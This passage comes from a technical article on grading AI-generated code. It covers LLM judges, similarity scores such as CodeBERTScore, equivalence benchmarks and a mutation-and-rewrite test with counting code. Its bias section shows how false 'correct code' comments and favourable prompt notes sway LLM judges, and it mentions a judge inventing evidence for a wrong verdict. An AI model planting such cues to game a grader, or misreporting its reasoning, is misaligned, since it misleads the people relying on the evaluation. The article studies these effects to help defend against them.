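| *ICE-Score* (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| *CodeJudge* (2024) | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 0.462 | 0.499 |
| *MATCH* (2025) | GPT-4o | 0.311 | 0.577 |

The last study grouped the snippets differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, GPT-4o, the strongest of the three judges, did worst, while CodeBERTScore didn't fall. A published correlation for a judge applies only to the prompt, model version and way of reading the replies that were tested.

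The grading script has to find the grade in the judge's reply, and part of Zhuo's code for this falls back to 0 if it can't. The generated code is then graded as worthless only because the reply was unreadable. It is safer to mark the grade as missing and ask the judge again.

### CodeJudge

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, argue that a judge should analyse code before grading it. Their method uses one prompt design for deciding whether code is correct and another for giving partial credit.

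To reach a verdict, the judge first writes an analysis of whether the candidate does everything the task requires. A second prompt contains only that analysis and a request for a yes-or-no answer.

For partial credit, the judge never chooses a number. It lists the candidate's faults from a fixed catalogue, and a formula turns the list into a score:

| Severity | Faults | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | missing import, no error messages, inefficient code | 0 |
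| Small | edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | logic error | 50 |
| Fatal | undefined name, unfinished code | 100 |

score = max(0, 1 − total penalty / 100)

D has no faults and scores 1. C has a logic error and scores 0.50. A scores 0.95 if the judge classifies the lost zeros as an unhandled edge case, which carries a penalty of 0.05, and 0.50 if it classifies them as a logic error. Tong and Zhang chose the penalties that gave the best correlation on 32 HumanEval tasks, so a team with other priorities has no particular reason to keep them.

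With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the fault list had a tau of 0.538 with the CoNaLa grades when the judge saw no reference solution, and only 0.457 when it did. Tong and Zhang suspect that the judge paid too much attention to differences from the reference. For yes-or-no verdicts on longer programs, the reference helped every time:

| Verdicts that agreed with the tests | HumanEval-X | BigCodeBench | APPS, competition problems |
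|---|---|---|---|
| With reference | 81% | 75% | 68% |
| Without reference | 73% | 55% | 57% |

BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call many libraries. The pattern makes sense if a reference helps most when the judge would struggle to solve the task itself.

Llama 3 70B, a stronger judge, gained less from the elaborate prompt. Its tau on CoNaLa was 0.583 with a one-sentence request for a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, and 0.628 with the fault list.

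Tong and Zhang also read 600 wrong verdicts, many of them on the competition problems. In 53% the judge had misinterpreted the code's logic, in 26% it had misinterpreted the task, and in 21% it had required error handling that the task often didn't need. Adding a general instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy on HumanEval-X by about three points. Sometimes the judge wrote a corrected program and graded that instead.

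### Juries, search and small judges

Later designs mostly use more computation per grade or try to fit the same ability into a smaller model. SE-Jury, the method in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, treats five ways of assessing a program as separate judges and picks a team of them for the task. One of the five is to ask directly for a grade, as ICE-Score does. The paper reports more accurate scores than ICE-Score.

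*MCTS-Judge* (2025) breaks the verdict into smaller questions about different aspects of the program. It chooses which questions to pursue with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of steps and concentrates on the promising ones. This doubled the accuracy of a 16-billion-parameter model on APPS, making it more accurate than OpenAI's o1 models while using a third as many tokens.

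*CODE-DITING* (2025) is a cross between a judge and a trained scorer. It trains models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on reasoning written by a much larger model. The trained models check whether a program does what the description asks, without a reference solution. The smaller one performed about as well as a general reasoning model nearly five times its size. Like *MCTS-Judge*, *CODE-DITING* mainly checks whether the code is correct, so neither design gives A more credit than B without some change.

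Using multiple agents or a newer model doesn't reliably bring a judge closer to human opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human ratings of code summaries, commit messages and readability. SE-Jury, another multi-agent method and three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) showed no consistent gain over the judges from the original studies, one of which was GPT-4. Those older judges agreed with the human raters less well than one human rater agreed with the rest. All these ratings are partly a matter of taste, and newer judges have improved a lot on tasks that have a right answer.

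### How accurate current judges are

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged code poorly in *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024). On the simplest tasks, the best models scored about 50 out of 100 on macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each type of verdict. Models often failed to judge other people's solutions to problems they could solve themselves.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs. Most pairs were two programs for the same competition problem, one that passed every test and one that failed, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. In the rest of the benchmark, judges chose between test cases.

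| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% |
| Self-Taught, 70 billion parameters, trained as a judge | 56% |
| AceCodeRM, 32 billion parameters, a trained scorer for code | 55% |

The top three are "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning mattered more than model size or special training as a judge.

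Judging also gets harder as the generators improve. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at the same problem. It succeeded 82% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% on its own. Every other judge in that test also did much worse on the Gemini programs, so the difference isn't just due to Gemini grading its own work.

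The most awkward result for partial credit is that judges often give a correct program and an incorrect one the same grade. When Jiang and colleagues had judges grade each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, graded the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 47%. Asking the judge to compare two programs directly avoids ties, but five candidates make ten pairs, and each pair needs two runs because the order of the programs can change the answer.

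The most recent figures are much better, at least for short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on correct and buggy versions of short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. Most of the six are cheaper models, so cost is no longer a good reason to use a weak judge.

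Farrag's study repeats an experiment from earlier in 2026, Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, with very different results. In the original experiment, GPT-4o rejected 58.5% of the correct HumanEval solutions when it had to explain its verdict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 34.1%. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the original models' false rejection rate averaged 60.7%. The newer models Farrag tested had a rate of 20.3% with the original labels and 5.9% with corrected ones. Many of the rejections counted as false under the original labels were right. Farrag found real defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit against the strongest public tests.

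Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore still lowers accuracy on correct code by about two percentage points. But when a model rightly rejected a program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. This suggests another way to grade near-correct code, by having the judge repair it and measuring how much had to change. Farrag didn't test that idea.

Judges are still much worse at predicting which of two programs a developer will prefer. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-5 matched the developer's choice for 63% of code completions and 53% of edits, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 68% and 54%. Human annotators did considerably better on both, though on a small sample.

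### A grading prompt for the dictionary task

The following prompt combines ICE-Score's scale with several lessons from *CodeJudge*. It grades candidate A for the effort left, as the CoNaLa programmers did.

```text
Grade a short Python program. Do not rewrite or correct it.

TASK
Get rid of None values in dictionary d.

REFERENCE SOLUTION (one right answer; others may look different)
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v is not None}

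PROGRAM TO GRADE
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v}

Work in this order.
1. List what the task requires.
2. Choose four valid inputs, including unusual ones. For each,
   work out what the reference and the program return.
3. List the differences in behaviour. Ignore method, naming and
   style. Do not expect error handling the task does not mention.
4. Choose a grade:
   4 = right for every valid input
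   3 = one small change would make it right
   2 = needs large changes, but worth starting from
   1 = relevant, but starting again would be quicker
   0 = no use for this task

Reply with one JSON object whose keys are, in this order:
"requirements", "inputs", "differences", "grade"
```

The grade comes last so that the judge writes its analysis first. Tong and Zhang saw a judge give a wrong verdict and then produce false evidence for it. The prompt doesn't mention zeros, because a hint written for A would make the judge look better than it is. If the judge's analysis includes a dictionary containing a zero or an empty string, A should get 3. D should get 4, C should get 3 and B should get 0 or 1.

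When a task has no reference solution, the prompt leaves out the reference block and the judge has to work out the right results itself. The prompt should always include the full task description. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* that judges did far better with the problem statement than with only a label identifying the problem.

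A grade's meaning depends on how the scale is worded. *DevBench* (2026) had a judge rate code completions for relevance and helpfulness. GPT-5.5 passed the most tests (43.5% pass@1), but the judge rated it below Llama 4 Maverick, which passed fewer. A team that wants to know whether code is correct should ask the judge that in a separate yes-or-no prompt.

### Cost, repeatability and unfamiliar tasks

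The times below come from two studies that used different hardware and programs, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The figures for CodeScore and the tests are calculated from the running times Dong and colleagues report for HE-Eval.

| Method | Seconds per program |
|---|---|
| CodeScore | 0.015 |
| Running 8 tests | 0.9 |
| Running 108 tests | 10 |
| CodeJudge verdict, GPT-3.5 | 2.4 |
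| CodeJudge verdict, Llama 3 70B on two GPUs | 8 |

CodeScore could grade the 32,800 HumanEval samples from the Codex study in about eight minutes. GPT-3.5 would need most of a day to grade them one at a time. Running judges in parallel would shorten that, but a thinking model would take longer per verdict because it writes far more text. Using a judge is no faster than running eight existing tests, but it avoids the work of writing the tests and setting up an environment.

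A trained scorer with fixed weights gives a program the same grade every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. But retraining can produce a noticeably different scorer. Over five training runs, one version of MATCH had an average Spearman correlation of 0.58 for Java, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

A model used as a judge can give the same program different grades on different runs. Zhuo made the replies more consistent by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 0. Farrag couldn't do this for five of six models because they ran through a service that didn't pass on such settings. Hosted models can also become unavailable. Ghoummaid and colleagues couldn't get the version of GPT-3.5 that ICE-Score was built on, so they used GPT-4o. A team that wants to compare grades over several months should either run an open model itself or keep a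 fixed set of programs to regrade whenever the judge changes.

Both trained and prompted models have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. AceCodeRM was trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, but it was barely better than guessing on the harder problems and stronger programs of *CodeJudgeBench*. General judges do better, but most of the good results come from HumanEval and MBPP, which have been public for years, so a judge may have seen the solutions in training.

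Amin and colleagues avoided this by using 13 new, unpublished contest problems, with 517 attempts by people working with AI tools. They asked judge models for the probability that the contest system had accepted each attempt. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude reached 0.70 and Gemini 0.77. Combining the rankings of four judges scored about 0.07 higher than the average judge, but no higher than the best one. Contest problems are also harder than HumanEval's, so these lower figures don't prove that memory explains the higher ones.

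Teams would most like to replace tests with a judge when working in rarer languages. Farrag cites *RTLReview-Bench*, a 2026 study in which 12 current models judged code in Verilog, the chip-design language. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A team can check whether its judge rejects many correct programs by having it grade a few dozen that the team already knows are correct.

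## Checking whether a similarity score tracks correctness

Grading by similarity assumes that a program is more likely to work the closer it is to the reference solution. That assumption often fails for code, because changing one word can reverse what a program does, and two correct programs can share almost no words. Candidates C and D of the dictionary task show both problems.

### A missing word and a different method

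The simplified calculation that gave C an embedding score of 0.99 also works for D. It again uses 0.8 as the similarity of an unshared word's best match. Not counting punctuation, D has 11 words, and 5 of them (`is`, `not`, `None`, `d` and `items`) are also in the reference. D lacks the other 8 of the reference's 13 words.

precision = (5 + 6 × 0.8)/11 = 0.89

recall = (5 + 8 × 0.8)/13 = 0.88

F1 = 0.88

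C, which keeps exactly what it should delete, scores 0.99, and D, which is correct, scores 0.88. The 0.8 is an assumption, but any other value below 1 also puts C ahead, because C lacks one word while D and the reference have 14 unmatched words between them. With a real encoder, D could score higher only if removing `not` greatly changed the embeddings of C's other words.

Measurements on similar programs suggest that such changes are small. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) compared three kinds of pairs of Python programs. In the first, one program was a faster version of the other. In the second, the two solved different problems. In the third, one was a copy of the other with a single small change, and the researchers kept only copies that gave the wrong output on every input tried. The table shows average scores.

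| Pair | CodeBERTScore | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | CodeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different code | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| One small change, always wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Different problems | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The broken copies ranked first on all four scores. CodeScore's result is the most disappointing, because the model was trained to estimate pass ratios and the true ratio for these copies is 0.

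The researchers also took 1,000 pairs of programs with identical behaviour and measured how alike each pair looked by averaging edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity. A score that measured behaviour would not correlate with this average, but CodeBERTScore's Spearman correlation with it was 0.88.

One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether a text reads the same backwards. It compares letters from the two ends with `!=`. Changing that to `==` makes the function wrong for every palindrome except the empty text, yet the two versions look 99% alike. A correct one-line version that reverses the text looks only 48% like the original. (The paper gives the broken version a functional similarity of 0, which is slightly harsh, since both versions correctly reject "abc".)

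Small changes also matter in real software. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared the CodeBERT embeddings of vulnerable functions with those of their repaired versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.9988.

### Naik's audit of ten models

CodeBERTScore could still be useful if such cases were rare in the code models actually write. Naik tested this in 2024 on 164 HumanEval tasks and 257 MBPP tasks, using eight open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, all of which are now old. With one program per model and task, that makes 4,210 programs.

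| Measure | Correlation with passing the tests |
|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.19 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.10 |

CodeBERTScore's correlation of 0.16 with test results accounts for less than 3% of their variation. Plain edit similarity, which needs no neural network, did slightly better. Kendall's tau between the two metrics was 0.72, so they put about 86% of pairs in the same order. This suggests that CodeBERTScore largely measures edit similarity.

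Naik suggests using the similarity score to estimate how much editing a program needs. The audit doesn't test this directly, because it uses edit similarity as a stand-in for effort and didn't have anyone edit the programs. Dibia and colleagues had found that edit similarity was only a moderate guide to programmers' ratings. A team that wants edit similarity can also calculate it directly, with very little computation.

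Averages for whole models can go badly wrong too:

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks passed | CodeBERTScore | Edit similarity | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarChat2 | 36.6% | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.238 |
| HumanEval | WizardCoder | 2.4% | 0.737 | 0.255 | 0.191 |
| MBPP | CodeGemma | 49.4% | 0.749 | 0.229 | 0.299 |
| MBPP | WizardCoder | 1.2% | 0.752 | 0.237 | 0.207 |

On HumanEval, StarChat2 solved 15 times as many tasks as WizardCoder but received a far lower similarity score. CodeBERTScore and edit similarity rank the models incorrectly in both comparisons, while chrF ranks them correctly.

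These models' output may have been faulty. StarChat2's average of 0.500 is well below the 0.71 that Dristi and Dwyer measured for unrelated Python programs, so some of its answers may have been empty or contained no code. WizardCoder has 13 billion parameters but passed almost no tasks, while models half its size passed more than half of them, so a formatting fault may have broken programs that were otherwise reasonable. The inversion is real either way, but it may reflect faulty output more than the models' ability. An average below the baseline for unrelated code is a reason to read some of the programs before drawing conclusions.

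### Separating models and ranking them

Naik also counted how often the difference between two models was statistically significant under each score. Ten models make 45 pairs, or 90 comparisons over the two benchmarks. The difference was significant in 58 comparisons under CodeBERTScore, more than under any other score, and in none under exact match.

That result shows that CodeBERTScore gives different models different averages, but not that better models get higher ones. The gap between StarChat2 and WizardCoder is 0.237 over 164 tasks, which is far too large to be chance, yet the worse model has the higher average. Average program length would probably separate many models too, even though it doesn't measure correctness.

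Ranking models is a separate question from grading single programs, and Naik's published averages allow a rough answer. CodeBERTScore puts the model with the higher pass rate first in 77 of the 90 comparisons, and chrF does so in 82. The totals are high partly because two of the models passed almost nothing, which makes many comparisons easy. Where two models' pass rates were within ten points of each other, CodeBERTScore ordered 19 of 26 pairs correctly. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise in single grades, so a score with a correlation of 0.16 can still rank very unequal models correctly.

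### What renaming does to the score

A good score shouldn't change when a program's behaviour stays the same. Naik tested this by renaming functions and replacing variable names with generic ones such as `var2`.

| Change | Average CodeBERTScore | Kendall's tau with the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | |
| Variables renamed in the candidate | 0.847 | 0.81 |
| Variables renamed in the reference | 0.842 | 0.82 |
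| Variables renamed in both | 0.904 | 0.81 |
| Same function name in both | 0.881 | 0.93 |
| Different function names | 0.872 | 0.92 |

Renaming the variables reversed the order of about one pair of programs in ten (a tau of 0.81), though Naik calls the score robust because the order stayed much the same. Renaming them only in the candidate lowered the average score by 0.032, more than the gap of 0.019 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on HumanEval. A model that tends to use long variable names could score that much lower without making any more mistakes.

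Robustness to renaming also says nothing about whether a score detects bugs. A score that gave every program 0.8 would be perfectly robust.

### Why the original paper found a higher correlation

Zhou and colleagues, who created CodeBERTScore, had reported a tau of 0.42 with HumanEval test results in Python, while Naik reported a point-biserial correlation of 0.16. These measures use different scales, but both can be converted to how often a passing program scores higher than a failing one. Zhou's figure means about 71% of the time. Naik's would mean about 59% if the scores of passing and failing programs followed bell curves of equal width. The real scores are lopsided, so the second conversion is rough, but a gap remains.

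Some of the gap could come from how the programs were grouped. Zhou and colleagues compared programs only with others written for the same task, while Naik seems to have pooled everything. Suppose the passing and failing programs for one task score 0.75 and 0.70, and those for another score 0.95 and 0.90. The passing program scores higher within each task, so tau is 1. But if all four programs are pooled, the point-biserial correlation is 0.24, because scores differ much more between tasks than between passing and failing programs.

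The settings differed too. Zhou and colleagues tuned the encoder layer and used F3, while Naik used F1.

Maveli and colleagues repeated the HumanEval comparison in Python and got a tau of 0.45 and a Pearson correlation of 0.40. The Pearson figure is directly comparable with Naik's 0.16, so the choice of coefficient can't explain most of the gap. The biggest difference between Zhou's study and Naik's is probably the programs they graded. Zhou and colleagues graded only programs by Codex, which presumably had a fairly uniform format. Naik graded programs by ten models with different coding styles, and two of those models failed almost every task but still had average similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.76. A score can be reasonably good at picking the better of two programs by the same model but poor at comparing programs by different models.

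### Can code models recognise equivalent programs?

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. A score that reliably indicated whether a program is equivalent to the reference solution would amount to a test of correctness. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, but a model might still do so for most ordinary ones.

CodeBERTScore had an average precision of 47.45 on SeqCoBench, the 2024 benchmark by Maveli and colleagues, which is only slightly better than a random ranking. Of the 4,415 pairs of programs in the test set, 1,860 are equivalent, 850 differ by one operator or value, and 1,705 are unrelated.

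CodeBERTScore's ranking was probably far from random, though. A score that ranked all 850 changed programs first, then all the equivalent rewrites, and then the unrelated programs would have an average precision of 47.0, close to CodeBERTScore's result. This doesn't prove that CodeBERTScore ranked the pairs this way, but that is the order one would expect from a score that measures resemblance.

Prompting a general model worked much better. GPT-4o mini reached 84 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder reached 85. StarCoder2 rose from 51 to 98 when the prompt included two worked examples, so its low first result was probably due more to the prompt than to an inability to compare code.

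SeqCoBench's small, mechanical changes are easy for a strong model. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some pairs are contest solutions that use different algorithms, and others come from compilers and similar tools that heavily rearrange a program to make it faster. The best of 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 84% on contest solutions with different algorithms but only 59% on CUDA programs, which run on graphics processors.

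On CUDA programs, o3-mini correctly judged only 27.5% of equivalent pairs, compared with 90.5% of non-equivalent pairs. The second figure overstates how well it detects differences, because the non-equivalent programs came from different tasks. When the researchers took an equivalent pair and deleted one line that synchronises parallel calculations, o3-mini still called the broken program equivalent. A judge that makes these errors would mark down correct programs like D and miss faults like C's.

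Those models are from early 2025 or before. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) has since added pairs of human-written programs in C++, Java and Python, including pairs whose programs are in different languages. Other recent tests require a proof of equivalence, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), six models, three of them specialised theorem provers, had to prove that pairs of programs for number sequences were equivalent. No model produced a proof for most of the tasks that a one-line proof script can settle.

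*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts differed greatly in the proofs they could build. Qwen3.8-27B correctly predicted the outputs of both programs for over 90% of pairs but produced the fewest valid proofs. Models also accepted 27 of 411 individual claims that an automatic logic checker had refuted. That 6.6% error rate may be acceptable for grading, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's confident explanation as a proof.

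The embeddings of newer models move less when a program is rewritten, which should help candidates like D, but they may also barely move when the change is a bug. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) measured this movement in 14 models and found that it was smaller in models that were better at finding code by its function. Kapoor and Khan tested the effect of bugs, though they compared programs with a task description instead of a reference solution. A version with one bug scored at least as high as the correct program in 44.3% of comparisons, and putting two to four bugs into the same function hardly changed the result.

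### The mutation and rewriting test

Published correlations depend so much on the programs and settings that a team should test a score on its own kind of code. It should run real output to measure how well the score works in practice, and use constructed pairs to help explain the results.

1. **Run a sample.** Take about 100 tasks that have tests, and several candidates for each. Run them all. For each task with both passes and failures, pair every passing program with every failing one and count how often the passing one scores higher. Current models solve most simple tasks, so getting enough failures may take harder tasks.
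2. **Break correct programs.** Change one operator or condition in each reference solution. MutPy, a free tool, does this automatically for Python. Keep only versions that fail a test, because some changes have no effect, such as `<=` for `<` where the two values are never equal.
3. **Rewrite correct programs.** Rename variables in some copies. In others, use a different method, change the kind of loop or add code that does nothing. A language model can write these.
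4. **Check every rewrite by running it** on many inputs next to the original, and keep only those that always agree with it.
5. **Score everything against the reference** and count how often a working program beats a broken one.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but omitting it can spoil the results. Dristi and Dwyer had GPT-4 write faster versions of programs, then generated 2,000 inputs for each function. The original and faster versions gave the same output on 98.5% of inputs on average, so some of the rewrites were wrong. The inputs also have to be valid. If a function takes a sorted list and its length, random values for the two will produce meaningless disagreements.

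Programs written to be wrong also need checking. When Kapoor and Khan asked Claude models to write wrong programs, 127 of the first 400 passed their tests.

A test that used only broken near-copies and working rewrites would have a serious flaw, because a score could get full marks by always choosing the program that looks *less* like the reference. The constructed programs should therefore include all four combinations:

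| | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the reference | Reference with `k` renamed to `key` | C |
| Looks different | D | D without its `not` |

Edit similarity gives the renamed reference 0.92, C 0.91 and D 0.19. It correctly ranks the renamed reference just above C, but it also ranks C far above D. A score that increased with difference from the reference would rank D above C, but it would also rank the broken version of D above the renamed reference. The most useful comparison is between D and its broken version, because both look about equally different from the reference.

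The same flaw makes one promising result hard to interpret. Dristi and Dwyer retrained a small version of CodeScore on their own pairs, and its average error on unseen pairs of the same type fell from 0.46 to 0.07. In that data, near-copies are mostly wrong and different-looking programs are nearly always right, so the scorer may have learned only to treat resemblance as a sign of incorrect code. The retrained model's error on CodeScore's original type of data rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48.

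This function does the counting:

```python
def share_in_order(score, tasks, working, broken):
    shares = []
    for task in tasks:
        points = []
        for good in task[working]:
            for bad in task[broken]:
                g = score(good, task["reference"])
                b = score(bad, task["reference"])
                points.append(1 if g > b else 0.5 if g == b else 0)
        if points:
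            shares.append(sum(points) / len(points))
    return sum(shares) / len(shares)
```

`score` is any function that grades a program against a reference, and each task stores two lists of programs, `working` and `broken`. A tie counts as half. Each task has equal weight, so one with fifty broken versions doesn't dominate the result. The same function also works on the real output from step 1, with passing and failing candidates as the two lists.

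A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 100 tasks, the standard error is at most 0.05, so anything between about 0.4 and 0.6 could be luck. A result well below 0.5 for D-like programs against C-like ones means the score tracks appearance.

Results are best reported separately for each combination and each type of rewrite, because averages can hide large differences. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested systems trained to find equivalent code. On a set of contest programs, one based on CodeBERT lost 74 points when the researchers added redundant code, but only 0.1 when they reordered the programs' code.

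If the two parts of the test disagree, the sample of real output should count for more. Real bugs are often messier than a swapped operator, and a model may rarely produce failing code that nearly matches the reference, so a score could do badly on the constructed pairs and still sort most real output correctly. A better model's failures may be much closer to correct code, so the check on real output is worth repeating with each new model.

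## Testing the grading model for bias

A grading model is biased when its grades depend on something irrelevant to what they are meant to measure, such as a comment, the order of two programs or the name of the model that wrote them. Averaging over a few hundred tasks removes most of the effect of random mistakes, but if a score tends to overrate one model's programs, adding more tasks only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Comparing the score with test results shows how often it is wrong, but not which programs benefit from its mistakes.

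You can test for most of these biases by changing only the irrelevant feature and checking whether the grade changes.

### Resemblance to the reference's author

A similarity score rewards a candidate for resembling the reference solution, including in ways that reflect only its author's habits. Suppose the author of the dictionary task had preferred `filter` and written D as the reference. Edit similarity is the same in both directions, so a model that writes the original one-line solution would score 0.19 instead of 1.00, though its program is just as correct. A model that usually writes `filter` would score higher.

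This matters most when a language model wrote the reference, because that model or a closely related one may be among those being compared. No published study seems to have tested directly whether similarity scores favour the reference's author, but indirect evidence suggests that they do. Dristi and Dwyer found that CodeBERTScore closely follows how alike two programs look, and in Naik's test the score fell when only a candidate's variable names changed. A model's code would probably share much more than variable names with a reference written by the same model.

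A team can check the grading model for bias with programs from two models, X and Y. For every task, each model writes a reference and then, separately, a candidate. The team keeps only the tasks where all four programs pass the tests, so differences in correctness can't explain differences in score. The averages below are invented.

| | Candidates by X | Candidates by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reference by X | 0.92 | 0.86 |
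| Reference by Y | 0.87 | 0.91 |

X leads by 0.06 on its own references and trails by 0.04 on Y's, so its average lead is 0.01. Writing the references shifts the score gap in the writer's favor by half the difference between the two gaps, (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05. A team that used only X's references would have reported a lead six times the average.

Using references by several authors should reduce the advantage. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, computes CodeBLEU against every available reference and keeps the highest score. Models' average CodeBLEU scores there broadly agreed with their functional correctness, but this doesn't show how much the extra references helped. If only one model's references are available, the safest choice is to leave that model and closely related models out of the comparison.

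### Comments, names and unused code

An LLM judge takes in the whole text of a program, including parts that have no effect when it runs. Here is candidate A with a comment added:

```python
# Correct: removes None and keeps everything else
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v}
```

The comment is false, because the code also removes zeros, but it may make a judge more likely to accept the program.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 beginner problems from the contest site AtCoder, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per problem. They deleted all comments, then made six kinds of edit that don't change what a program does. They gave the judges the task and the program but no reference solution. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Python.

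| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| An unused function added | 77.7% | 67.2% |

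The edits mostly change how strict the judge is. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, accuracy is 73.9% without an edit and between 71% and 76% with each of the six. The comment suggesting a beginner raises it slightly because GPT-4o was too lenient without the comment. Reporting only overall accuracy would therefore hide most of the effect.

Some models comment far more than others, so the change in strictness could distort a ranking. A model whose comments confidently describe what the code is supposed to do could gain an advantage over one that writes code without comments. If every candidate had the same kind of comments, the change would do little harm.

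Moon and colleagues found bias in all six judges they tested, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant to it. Adding the "correct code" comment raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49% to 83%, but it also raised the share of incorrect ones it accepted from 17% to 42%. Comments describing a different task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

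Adding more useless code had a clearer effect. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, but rejected only 47% of incorrect ones, down from 64%. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

They also tried asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict, but only with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. This reduced the effect of the comments describing a different task from 11 points to 3 on correct programs. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and lowered rejection of incorrect ones by 7. The prompt also lowered average accuracy on unedited code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

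These judges are all old, and current ones may react differently. A team can repeat the experiment on its own judge with about a hundred correct and a hundred incorrect programs. The team should count how many verdicts change in each direction after each edit, and grade the unedited programs twice to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

### Notes beside the code and the order of programs

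A judge can also respond to information outside the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the pairs of good and bad answers from *CodeJudgeBench*, which cover writing code, repairing it and generating tests. They left both answers unchanged but added a note to the prompt, for example describing the first answer as "a refined revision". They meant every note to favour the first answer, and they tested each pair in both orders.

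For code generation, the next table shows roughly how often two small judges chose the first program, calculated from their accuracy with the programs in each order. The better program was first half the time, so an accurate judge would choose the first program 50% of the time.

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 46% |
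| A confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
| A refined revision | 85% | 56% |
| Agrees with an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| From the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder was right only 53% of the time, so it had little ability to judge the code itself. This may explain why the notes influenced it so much. Qwen3 was right 71% of the time, and the notes influenced it much less. But a general Qwen model, presumably Qwen3, gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, so its figures may not represent all the pairs.

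Zhao and colleagues also tested a hosted GPT model, whose version they didn't name, and reported results only for pairs with the better answer first. In code generation, the model chose the better answer 80% of the time without a note, 89% when the note called it refined and 70% when the note called it extended and highly detailed. Such notes can therefore affect a stronger judge too. The simplest precaution is to keep such information out of the prompt, including model names, version labels and other reviewers' opinions.

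Even without notes, one of the two Qwen models favored the first program and the other favored the second, so no single correction for order would work for every judge.

Newer and larger models have the same problem when the choice is difficult. Mittal and colleagues, who compared judges with developers' real choices, ran every pair in both orders. Their accuracy figures imply that judges changed their choice this often when the programs swapped places:

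| Judge | Code completions | Edits | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 36% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4's 68% agreement with developers on completions leaves these cases out. Counting them as wrong brings it down to 56%.

### Self-preference

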